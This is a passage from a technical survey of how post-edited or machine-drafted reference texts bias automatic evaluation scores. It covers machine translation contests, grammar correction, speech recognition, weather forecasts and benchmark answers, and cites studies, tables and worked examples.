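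They then read the three documents with the highest values and the three with the lowest. In the high-value documents, ONLINE-B had translated well and the reference differed from its output by a few small edits. In the low-value documents, ONLINE-B's output was poor and they found no trace of it in the reference. The translator may have discarded the output and translated from scratch.

Zero is only a rough threshold, though. ONLINE-B trails by about 4 or 5 points overall when scored against the new translations, so the reference for a document where it trails by only 1 point may also be post-edited. The difference can also be positive by chance, since the average document has only 11 segments. A useful control would be to run the formula with one of the new translations in place of the official reference and count the documents with a positive difference.

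The second formula uses additional human translations. It treats the suspicious reference as if it were a system's output:

Detection 2 = BLEU(official reference against ONLINE-B) − BLEU(official reference against both new translations)

A positive value means the reference is closer to the machine translation than to two other human translations. BLEU between two texts is nearly the same in both directions here (28.91 and 28.90 for the official reference and the first new translation), so the value for the whole test set should be about 41 − 37 = 4. Replacing ONLINE-B with CUNI-DocTransformer gives about −1. Kloudová and colleagues found that the second formula ordered single documents similarly to the first.

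However, closeness to a machine does not by itself prove post-editing. The first new translation is closer to both machines than to either of the other human texts, although Kloudová and colleagues believe that its translator worked from scratch. The official reference is suspicious because it is closer to the worse of the two machines. For the same reason, the first formula is probably more useful than the second. It is also cheaper, since a contest already has every system's output but may not have a second human translation.

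### Mistakes that came with the machine's text

Shared mistakes are better evidence of post-editing than shared phrasing, because two people can easily choose the same words but are less likely to make the same mistake. Kloudová and colleagues examined 27 sentences in which the reference overlapped most with ONLINE-B's output, and found several errors that the editor had left in.

ONLINE-B misspelled the company name Endeavor Group Holdings as "Endeavour", and the reference has the same misspelling. In a story about a shooting, "officers" was translated with a Czech word for commissioned officers instead of police officers, and the error remained after editing. Another story mentions an invitation to a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at a mansion. The machine's Czech can be read as a dinner at a place called Taco Tuesday near the mansion, and the editor added a preposition that made this reading explicit.

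The editor also introduced errors. The machine had correctly translated "some 3 billion" cubic feet, a figure for the start of 2019, as "approximately 3 billion". The editor changed "approximately" to "current", which is wrong because the article dates from September, when the amount was already much higher. Other edits made no difference to quality.

Uncorrected errors like "Endeavour" favour ONLINE-B. The editing raised the raters' fluency scores by 2.70 points and their adequacy scores, which cover meaning, by 2.23. Kloudová and colleagues conclude that the editor noticed awkward Czech more readily than wrong meaning. If that is typical, the errors left in post-edited references will tend to be mistranslations that read smoothly.

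Kloudová and colleagues add that paraphrasing would probably remove traces like these, which may be another reason why paraphrased references improved BLEU in the experiment by Freitag and colleagues. They offer no evidence, however, that the German references from 2019 were also post-edited, which this explanation requires.

### Why the human ranking survived

WMT's official ranking for English to Czech came from people who compared each translation with the English source rather than the reference, so a bad reference could not affect how the systems ranked. The organisers also included the reference among the translations to be rated. The raters, who did not know which text was which, gave it 85.6, significantly more than any machine.

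The reference would probably have influenced raters who relied on it, but less than it influenced BLEU scores. The references in the 2017 speech translation data also influenced raters who relied on them.

Kloudová and colleagues were surprised that "mere post-editing" could produce the best translation in the contest. The official reference was a good translation but a poor standard for comparing systems, so checking a reference's quality can't show whether it is safe to use for that purpose.

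### How much of the machine's text is left

Researchers call the typical style of corrected machine output "post-editese". *Beyond Human-Only* cites a 2019 study by Antonio Toral that found that post-edits use simpler and more normalised language than translations written from scratch. Presumably an editor who sees an acceptable common word has little reason to look for a rarer one.

*Beyond Human-Only* also computes BLEU between a translation and its edited version to measure how much text the editor kept. A score of 100 would mean that the editor changed nothing.

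| Starting text | English to German, after human editing | Chinese to English, after human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translation | 95 | 88 |
| Best system in WMT's 2023 contest | 81 | 84 |
| Middle-ranked system | 70 | 68 |

Even the middle-ranked system's output kept most of its wording after post-editing. Edited versions of machine output, whichever system produced it, also resembled each other more than they resembled edited versions of human translations. A reference made from one system's output may therefore favour that system, and may also favour machine systems in general over a human translator.

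The 2020 Czech reference is much further from the text it was edited from, with a BLEU of 41. Some of that distance must come from documents that the translator seems to have redone from scratch, and Czech word endings also make mismatches more likely. Although this reference was edited much more heavily than those in the table, it was still close enough to ONLINE-B to reverse a ranking.

### German in 2021

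A post-edited reference was found again the next year. *Findings of the 2021 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT21)* (Akhbardeh, Arkhangorodsky et al., 2021) reports that WMT had ordered two references from different agencies for several language pairs. One of the two for translation between German and English turned out to be a post-edited version of a competing online system's output. The organisers discarded it, and Microsoft paid for a replacement. The organisers of the metrics contest later provided another reference with Google's support.

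The organisers could discard the bad reference because they had a good one. But Akhbardeh and colleagues describe second references for only 8 of the 20 translation directions. In the other 12, discarding a reference would have made reference-based metrics unusable.

### A speech test set made by post-editing

*ACL 60/60* is different because its makers chose to post-edit its references and said so. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scientific society, wanted to make talks from its 2022 conference available in more languages. In *Evaluating Multilingual Speech Translation Under Realistic Conditions with Resegmentation and Terminology*, Salesky, Darwish and colleagues (2023) describe how they turned ten of the talks into two test sets, of 468 and 416 sentences, with translations into ten languages.

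A speech recognition service from Microsoft transcribed the talks, and annotators and a domain expert corrected the transcripts. Commercial systems then translated the transcripts, ModernMT into nine languages and Microsoft's translator into Farsi. Native speakers at the company Translated corrected this output, and a second person reviewed their work.

Salesky and colleagues scored the raw machine output against the finished references. The editors had made those references by correcting the same output, so the scores are for targeted references. The table gives results for five languages in the larger set.

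| Target language | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 65.9 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| French | 63.0 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
| German | 48.3 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Russian | 30.5 | 59.3 | 82.5 |
| Farsi | 25.3 | 54.9 | 76.8 |

BLEU drops by 40 points from Portuguese to Farsi and COMET by 11, but the smaller drop doesn't show that COMET depends less on wording. The languages differ in how good the machine output was and how much the editors had to reorder it, and scores from different languages aren't on the same scale. The published table also seems to contain a mistake, because nine of the ten COMET scores are identical to the last decimal for the two test sets, while BLEU and chrF differ.

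None of the three metrics reliably predicted how much editing a language would need. Japanese had the highest COMET score, 89.1, but was among the three languages that needed the most editing, along with Farsi and Russian. The machine translations into Farsi and Japanese kept too much of the English word order, so the editors had to move words around.

Salesky and colleagues list as a limitation that their references may favour systems similar to the ones that produced the drafts. But they point out that many translation vendors now only post-edit, so a client may not be able to buy a translation from scratch. If so, a rule against post-editing would mostly affect whether vendors disclose it.

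### Did the post-edited set mislead the metrics?

IWSLT used the *ACL 60/60* talks in its 2023 contest, together with TED talks for which professionals had written new references from scratch. In *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (Sperber, Bojar and colleagues, 2024), professional translators rated the systems' output against the source text, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of reference. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the human ratings for systems that translated complete recordings.

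| Target language | Systems | chrF, TED (from scratch) | chrF, ACL (post-edited) | COMET, TED (from scratch) | COMET, ACL (post-edited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 7 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Japanese | 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 8 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On average, chrF's correlation is slightly lower on the post-edited set (0.77 against 0.83) and COMET's is slightly higher (0.86 against 0.78). This would be expected if post-editing harmed a metric based on wording more than a trained one. But with five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.1, and the whole drop for chrF comes from Japanese.

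The comparison is a weak test in other ways too. The talks differ in subject and speakers as well as in how the references were made. Sperber and colleagues note that the systems were often far apart in quality, which makes them hard to misrank. A bias towards ModernMT's phrasing would show up only if an entrant's translations were phrased like ModernMT's.

A more informative result from the same study comes from the TED talks, which also had an older set of references. These were subtitles, which often shorten what the speaker said. For Chinese, chrF ranked the systems on the TED talks equally well with either set (0.89). Sperber and colleagues then pooled each system's TED and ACL results and correlated chrF with the human ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.90 with the from-scratch TED references and 0.34 with the subtitles. The ACL references were the same both times.

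So references can be adequate within one test set and still make its scores impossible to compare with another's. This matters to anyone who compares a system's score on *ACL 60/60* with its score on a test set translated from scratch. COMET did worse than chrF in this pooled comparison, with correlations between −0.36 and 0 for the three languages. Its lower sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't make its scores comparable across test sets either.

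### The case for post-editing

The main argument for post-edited references is that translations from scratch are often not very good. *Beyond Human-Only* compared 11 ways of producing a translation, using source texts from WMT's 2023 contest. Expert annotators marked the errors, and the table gives each method's average MQM penalty per segment (lower is better) and its cost relative to one professional translation.

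| Method | English to German | Chinese to English | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's original reference | 2.80 | 5.63 | not given |
| New professional translation | 3.79 | 2.05 | 1 |
| The same, after one human edit | 3.53 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
| The same, after two human edits | 3.70 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| The same, after a language model's edit | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Contest's best system, after one human edit | 2.98 | 1.87 | 0.6 |

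Only the last two methods were in the top group for both language pairs, where the groups reflect statistically significant differences. WMT's Chinese-to-English reference ranked last of the 11, behind the unedited output of a middle-ranked system (3.98). A metric that uses such a reference will often penalise correct translations.

The study kept its real costs confidential, and the 0.6 is its assumption, based on earlier research and internal statistics, that post-editing costs about 60% as much as translating. The quality figures are measured, and they suggest that some of the machine's errors may remain after post-editing. After a person edited the best English-to-German output, the share of segments with no errors rose from 34% to 46%, but 23% still had a penalty of 5 or more, the equivalent of a major error.

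The study mentions the warning from Popović and colleagues about bias, but it measures only the quality of these translations, not whether they work as references for comparing systems. The cheapest method in the top group starts from the output of the contest's winner, which for English to German was GPT-4. A reference made this way would favour the winner, as the Czech one favoured ONLINE-B.

Editing a human translation with a language model avoids that problem but may create a similar one. BLEU between the German translation and the version edited by Gemini 1.0 Ultra was 72, so the model had replaced a good part of the human's wording with its own. A related model entered in the contest might score higher because of this, but nobody in the study checked.

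The usual advice, to post-edit the output of a system outside the comparison, has become hard to follow. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems, including language models from most of the large developers and three popular online services. Seven teams had built on versions of Qwen, six on EuroLLM and four on Gemma, and 16 teams reported using synthetic training data. Almost any well-known model whose output an organiser post-edited would be related to several of the systems being compared.

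### What the rules say now

WMT's 2025 brief repeated the ban and the warning from 2020 but did not explain how WMT would detect post-editing. It also banned computer-assisted translation tools, which suggest stored or machine-made translations as the translator types.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues describe a quality check in which two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, scored each reference against the source, following a practice from the 2024 contest. This can catch a careless translation, but a good post-edit would pass easily, as the Czech one of 2020 probably would have. The check isn't very reliable for quality either. Command A scored the Icelandic reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, yet human raters put it 20 points ahead of the best machine. The two models gave the Serbian reference a higher average than the Icelandic one, but human raters placed the Serbian reference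 only in the fourth group.

The human raters put the reference in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. This weakens the argument that a ban on post-editing protects quality, though it doesn't suggest that the translators post-edited.

A biased reference could do more damage at WMT25 than in 2020, because automatic scores now help decide which systems people rate. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that WMT could afford to have people rate only about 18 systems per language pair. WMT chose them using an automatic ranking, which is the official result for the systems left out.

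For most language pairs, the ranking combined five metrics, partly to limit reference bias, and only two of them used the reference. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody knew whether the newer metrics worked, the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts whole words. If a translator had post-edited one system's output to make the reference in either language, no other metric would have offset that system's advantage. Organisers may also struggle to find a second translator in these languages to check the first one's work.

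WMT's 2026 labels show that a reference was post-edited, but not which system produced the output the translator corrected. Anyone with the competing outputs could look for that system by running the first detection formula on every pair of competitors and checking whether one is much closer to the reference than expected from its human ratings. If several competitors share a base model, the formula may identify only the model family.

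## Grammar correction, speech transcripts and model-written answers

A grammar correction system takes a sentence with mistakes, often written by a language learner, and returns a corrected version that keeps most of the words. Two careful editors often correct the same sentence differently, although the task seems to leave less room for legitimate variation than translation does. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, attribute this to a long tail of valid corrections, which no affordable number of references can cover. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JELV*, cite Choshen and Abend's estimate that even a short sentence has over 1,000 valid corrections on average. Most test sets have one or two references per sentence.

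Choshen and Abend add that this makes systems correct too few errors. A valid fix that isn't in the reference lowers the score, so leaving a mistake alone is often safer.

### Correcting the corrections

Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, measured how far scores rise with targeted references. They took 100 sentences from each of two English and two Russian test sets and kept the outputs that a correction system ranked first, second, fifth and tenth for each sentence. Annotators then post-edited each output with as few changes as possible, checking the source to preserve its meaning.

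One learner wrote that "the actors had a great performance". The independent reference changes "had" to "gave". The annotator left the tenth-ranked output, "the actors performed very well", unchanged, so it counts as a perfect correction against its own targeted reference but a poor one against the independent reference.

The scores below compare edits instead of whole sentences. Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that also appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the system made. The F-score combines them as 1.25PR / (0.25P + R), which gives precision more weight.

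| Test set | First output, independent reference | First output, targeted reference | Tenth output, independent reference | Tenth output, targeted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-14 (English) | 55.9 | 73.0 | 37.6 | 71.4 |
| BEA (English) | 58.4 | 77.8 | 34.9 | 71.3 |
| RULEC (Russian) | 50.5 | 67.1 | 23.4 | 55.0 |
| Lang8 (Russian) | 46.7 | 51.8 | 27.3 | 48.1 |

The first output, the one a user would see, gains 5 to 19 points when scored against a targeted reference. Only lower-ranked outputs gain the 20 to 40 points that Rozovskaya and Roth give in their summary. Lower-ranked outputs change more words and choose less predictable ones, so an independent reference misses more of their valid edits. In the BEA sentences, the independent reference contains 71 of the 220 edits in the tenth outputs, and the targeted one contains 168.

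Some of that increase is undeserved. If a system rewords a phrase that was already correct, the annotator has no reason to change it back, so the new wording becomes part of the targeted reference and counts as a successful correction. The independent BEA reference has 202 edits, while the targeted references have 217 for the first output and 282 for the tenth.

Counting only the edits that the annotator made avoids this problem. By that measure, the first and tenth BEA outputs are about equally good, with 86 and 87 edits. The Russian outputs get worse further down the list, from 119 edits to 186 in RULEC and from 168 to 225 in Lang8. Rozovskaya and Roth call this a slight degradation, which understates the increase of more than half in RULEC. Their conclusion that lower-ranked outputs are about as good as the first one holds better for English than for Russian.

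They also scored each output against the post-edits of the other three. In BEA, the first output scores 77.8 on its own post-edit and the tenth scores 71.3 on its own, but the first scores between 60.1 and 63.7 on the other outputs' post-edits. If the tenth output's post-edit were the only reference, the tenth would therefore beat the first by at least 7 points. The ranking also reverses in CoNLL-14. In RULEC the first output's lead shrinks from 12 points to about 3, and in Lang8 the first output can at best tie.

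All four outputs came from the same system, so they probably share more phrasing than outputs from rival systems would. But the study has only 100 sentences per test set, one annotator for each, and no human ratings to show which scores are closer to readers' opinions.

### Language models that rewrite

Annotators who write references for grammar correction are usually told to change as little as possible, whereas language models tend to rewrite the whole sentence. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested how metrics handle this difference by measuring how well the metrics agreed with human judgements of 12 correction systems from the SEEDA collection. They then added two sets of fluent rewrites and measured agreement again.

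| Metric | Needs a reference? | Correlation with human ranking, 12 systems | The same, with fluent rewrites added | Agreement with people on rewrite against conventional correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | Yes | 0.386 | −0.576 | 39.8% |
| BERTScore | Yes | −0.031 | −0.513 | 30.4% |
| GLEU | Yes | 0.224 | 0.526 | 52.7% |
| SOME | No | 0.901 | 0.943 | 67.1% |

ERRANT compares edits, GLEU is a version of BLEU for grammar correction, and SOME uses models trained on human ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning. When people chose between a rewrite and a conventional correction, ERRANT and BERTScore gave the preferred one the higher score less than half the time, even though BERTScore compares embeddings. GLEU's correlation with human judgments rises when the rewrites are added, so not all reference-based metrics behave this way.

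The fall in ERRANT's correlation is partly due to the use of Pearson's correlation, which two extreme points among 14 can strongly influence. The rank correlation falls less, from 0.364 to −0.130, though it still changes sign.

*JELV* uses a trained classifier to check edits that are missing from the reference and counts the valid ones as correct. In the test by Ryu and colleagues, a metric built on this classifier has a correlation of 0.967 with the human ranking, or 0.946 when the rewrites are added. This result isn't directly comparable with ERRANT's, because the metric also includes a fluency score and Zhan and colleagues tuned its weights on part of SEEDA. Still, it suggests that a program can do some of a post-editor's work by accepting valid wording.

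*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,730 cases in which a correction by a version of GPT-4o differed from the reference. The correction was judged better than the reference in 35.6% of cases, equally good in 38.2% and worse in 26.2%. Two other language models agreed on the verdict in about 64% of cases, and people decided the rest. Those models may favor phrasing like GPT-4o's, so the 35.6% figure is less certain than the finding that most differences are not errors.

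However, *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) treats rewriting as a fault when users want minimal edits. A teacher who wants to show a learner which words were wrong, for example, has good reason to mark down a system that replaces the whole sentence. In the D = E + V model, an unnecessary rewrite belongs to E when the user wants minimal edits and to V when the user wants fluent text, so an evaluator has to decide what the system is for before choosing references.

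### Professional editors who lose to machines

Even editors told to avoid rewriting can score poorly against independent references. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional editors to correct 5,789 sentences from the BEA and CoNLL-14 test sets with minimal edits. For each sentence, one editor worked from the source, another from the output of the tool GECToR, and a third from the output of the tool GEC-PD.

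| Text scored on BEA's official references | F-score |
|---|---|
| Professional correction of the source | 48.3 |
| GECToR's output | 64.9 |
| GECToR's output after professional editing | 51.6 |
| Best published system in the comparison | 80.5 |

Professional editing of GECToR's output lowered its score by 13 points. Recall rose from 58.4 to 71.4 because the editors made corrections that the tool had missed, but precision fell from 66.8 to 48.2 because they also made many changes that the references lack. BLEU also fell when a translator improved ONLINE-B's Czech. The best system has probably learned to make the kinds of edits that the annotators made, so its score of 80.5 doesn't show that it corrects English better than professionals.

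The three sets of corrections also show traces of their starting points. Vadehra and colleagues scored each set against the other two. In CoNLL-14, the post-edits of the two tools scored 57.4 and 59.1, while the corrections written from the source scored 54.1. The gap is small, but one would expect it if editors leave in wording that both tools produce. The data could also be used to test directly whether post-edited references favor the tool they started from, by scoring GECToR and GEC-PD on each other's post-edits.

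Post-editing can reveal differences between systems that score about the same against an independent reference. Östling, Gillholm and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction*, post-edited 960 corrections of Swedish learners' sentences. For the most advanced learners, GPT-3 and an older neural system had almost the same GLEU scores, 0.65 and 0.63, but an editor had to change an average of 5.0% of the characters in GPT-3's corrections and 8.7% in the older system's. The GLEU scores and the post-edits came from different sentences, and a single annotator did nearly all the editing, but raters also gave GPT-3 higher marks for grammar and fluency. It did no better than the others at preserving meaning.

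### Speech transcripts

Speech recognition leaves much less freedom because the recording fixes the words. The standard metric is word error rate (WER), which is TER without the shifts. A transcriber can't use a synonym or reverse two clauses, but still has to choose between "is not" and "isn't", "forty two" and "42", or British and American spelling.

These choices can change a single sentence's score a lot. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference reads "Hactar analysed, that the answer is not forty two!" The recogniser's version has "analyzed", "isn't" and "42", and starts with a lowercase letter. Its WER is 67%. Removing capitals and punctuation lowers the WER to 56%, and a program that also standardizes spelling, contractions and numbers lowers it to zero. Evaluators usually run a program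 of this kind before scoring, which removes most of V without a post-editor.

*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) describes how a linguist checked the reference transcripts for Switchboard, a well-known set of telephone conversations. Most of the corrections were to contractions, because a script had expanded all of them into separate words. The linguist could consult four human transcripts but no speech recogniser's output, which avoided favouring any of the recognisers.

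Small differences in a reference can also distort comparisons between groups of speakers. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (2021), recognisers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft seemed to do much worse on rural speakers than on urban ones. The human transcribers, who lived in cities, had corrected the rural speakers' grammar despite instructions not to, so the recognisers lost points for transcribing what the speakers had said. The gap disappeared after the researchers cleaned the references.

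Correcting a speech recogniser's draft is now a normal way to make transcripts. *Human–machine collaboration in transcription* reports that the more than 72,000 transcribers at Rev correct a machine's draft. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) found that starting from a draft could halve transcription time, but warned that a careless transcriber may leave the recogniser's mistakes in place. *Don't Count on ASR to Transcribe for You* (Levit, Huang and colleagues, 2017) says that showing drafts to transcribers biases the transcripts and makes it hard to measure a new system's improvement over the old one. It proposes that one group write transcripts and a different group choose the best.

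Researchers still score speech recognisers against corrected machine drafts. Kuhn and colleagues corrected drafts from OpenAI's recogniser Whisper and used them as references to compare eleven services, including Whisper. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), annotators corrected drafts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the study used the corrected transcripts to score Chirp, another Google model. It also used human transcripts from *PriMock57* to score a recogniser from Deepgram. Because the study scored only one recogniser on each dataset, its results can't show whether Chirp scored better because the references began as Google drafts.

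These studies establish the direction of the bias better than its size, but a rough calculation shows why it could matter. Suppose two speech recognisers each get 5% of words wrong, and the transcriber who corrects the first one's draft to make the reference misses a tenth of its errors. Then 0.5% of the words in the reference are wrong. The first recogniser matches them, so its word error rate (WER) is measured as 4.5%. The second gets nearly all of those words right, but these count as errors against the reference, so its WER rises to about 5.5%. The two systems are equally accurate, but their scores differ by a full percentage point. Standardizing the spelling cannot remove this gap, because it comes from uncorrected errors in the reference.

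### Weather forecasts

SumTime-Mousam, an early data-to-text system, wrote marine forecasts for North Sea oil rigs from numerical weather predictions. Weathernews used it to draft 150 forecasts a day, which forecasters edited before sending them to customers. The system's developers at the University of Aberdeen, who had expected forecasters to change only what was wrong, compared 2,728 drafts from the summer of 2003 with the edited versions.

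A program split both versions into phrases that each described the weather at one time, then matched the phrases across versions. Of 73,041 phrases, 60% were identical in both versions, 30% had changes and 10% had no match, usually because the forecaster chose to mention different times. Within the changed phrases, 65% of the edits added or deleted words, 20% changed figures or directions, and 15% replaced other words.

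Some edits fixed real faults, such as the system's overuse of "then". Many did not:

- Three forecasters usually changed "easing" to "decreasing", while most of their colleagues were happy with "easing".
- Some forecasters found a mistake in the weather data and corrected it in the text instead of in the data, so the edit counted against the system's writing.
- One change often forced others. In one draft the wind strengthened in two steps, at midday and at midnight. A forecaster deleted the midday step, which meant also moving the wind direction into the next phrase and removing "then".

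Individual forecasters edited between 4% and 93% of phrases, and the one who edited 93% was among the most experienced. The developers concluded that edits were a good measure of how much work the system saved but a poor guide to its specific faults. By their estimate, editing a draft cost 15% as much as writing the forecast by hand. They recommended having all the editors correct the same texts first, to learn each person's habits.

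Early results from a separate study suggest that edits to content were more useful than edits to wording. Readers made the fewest mistakes on comprehension questions when a person had chosen the content and the system had chosen the words. Scoring the system against a targeted reference made by these forecasters would therefore have penalized it for some wording that worked well for readers. Because the data cover only one system, it is unclear whether scoring against its edited forecasts would favour it over a rival.

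### Reference answers that start as a model's draft

Experts who write reference answers for language-model benchmarks can also save time by correcting a model's draft instead of writing from scratch. How much this raises the scores of the drafting model and related models has to be inferred from similar tasks. The closest measurement is from WMT's 2026 translation data, where GPT-5.5 supplied some of the references and ranked much higher on chrF than with human raters. Nobody had edited those references, so that result probably overstates the effect of a corrected draft.

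Questions with one short answer leave almost no V, but missed errors can still distort the scores. Suppose a model drafts answers to 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the expert catches 80 of the 100 mistakes. The other 20 become official answers, so the model scores 920. A rival that answers 910 correctly, including 18 of those 20 questions, scores 892 because those 18 answers are marked wrong. A rival from the same family as the drafting model might repeat some of its mistakes and lose fewer points.

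Long answers add V, since two good answers can differ in wording, structure and the facts they include. A language model that grades against the reference may mark down a correct answer because it contains something the reference lacks, as happened with summaries. To measure how much post-edited references favour the model that wrote the draft, experts could correct drafts from two model families and write other answers from scratch. Evaluators could then score both families against all three sets of references. Popović and colleagues used this design for translation.

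Model-written references are also used in training. Zhan and colleagues had language models propose extra corrections for 38,692 sentences and kept those that their classifier labelled valid. Systems trained on the expanded set did better on CoNLL-14. Training on these corrections can't bias a test directly, but new systems could learn the phrasing of the models that wrote them.

### Does more freedom mean a bigger effect?

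The table orders the tasks roughly by how much two correct texts can differ. Weather forecasts are hard to place because forecasters use a narrow vocabulary but disagree about what to mention.

| Task | What can differ between correct texts | Effect of a targeted reference | Can one output's post-edit reverse a ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcripts | Spelling, contractions, numbers | Direction known, size not | Likely for close systems |
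| Grammar correction | Choice of fix, some rewording | F-score of first outputs rises by 5 to 19 points | Yes, in both English sets |
| Weather forecasts | Moments to mention, some wording | No independent reference | Only one system |
| Translation | Wording and word order | TER falls by 23 points in the 2006 Arabic test | Yes |
| Clinical notes | Wording and choice of facts | Average correlation with editing time rises from 0.37 to 0.59 | Not tested |
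| Long model answers | Wording, structure and facts | Inferred only | Inferred only |

Grammar correction and translation stay in the same order when edits are counted per 100 words. In the BEA sentences, which total 2,103 words, the first output differs from the independent reference on 159 edits and from a targeted reference on 114. That is a difference of about 2 edits per 100 words. The difference is about 5 for the tenth output and 23 for the Arabic translations.

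The order nearly disappears if we measure the share of the apparent error that a targeted reference removes. That share is 39% to 47% of the first output's shortfall from a perfect F-score in the English grammar sets, and 41% of the TER in the Arabic test. The F-score ignores words that nobody changes, so a few differences in wording make up a large share of what it counts. In the Russian sets, the targeted reference removes 34% and 10%, so the share also depends on the language, the system and the annotator.

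Clinical notes don't show a larger gain than translation either, although their writers have more freedom. The average correlation rose by 0.22 for notes, against 0.30 for BLEU in the nine language pairs that Graham and colleagues tested. This comparison is loose because the two correlations measure different things and the gain for notes partly reflects the shared editing. How close the systems are also matters more than how much freedom the task allows, since a bias of even one point could determine which of two speech recognisers scores better when each gets 5% of words wrong.
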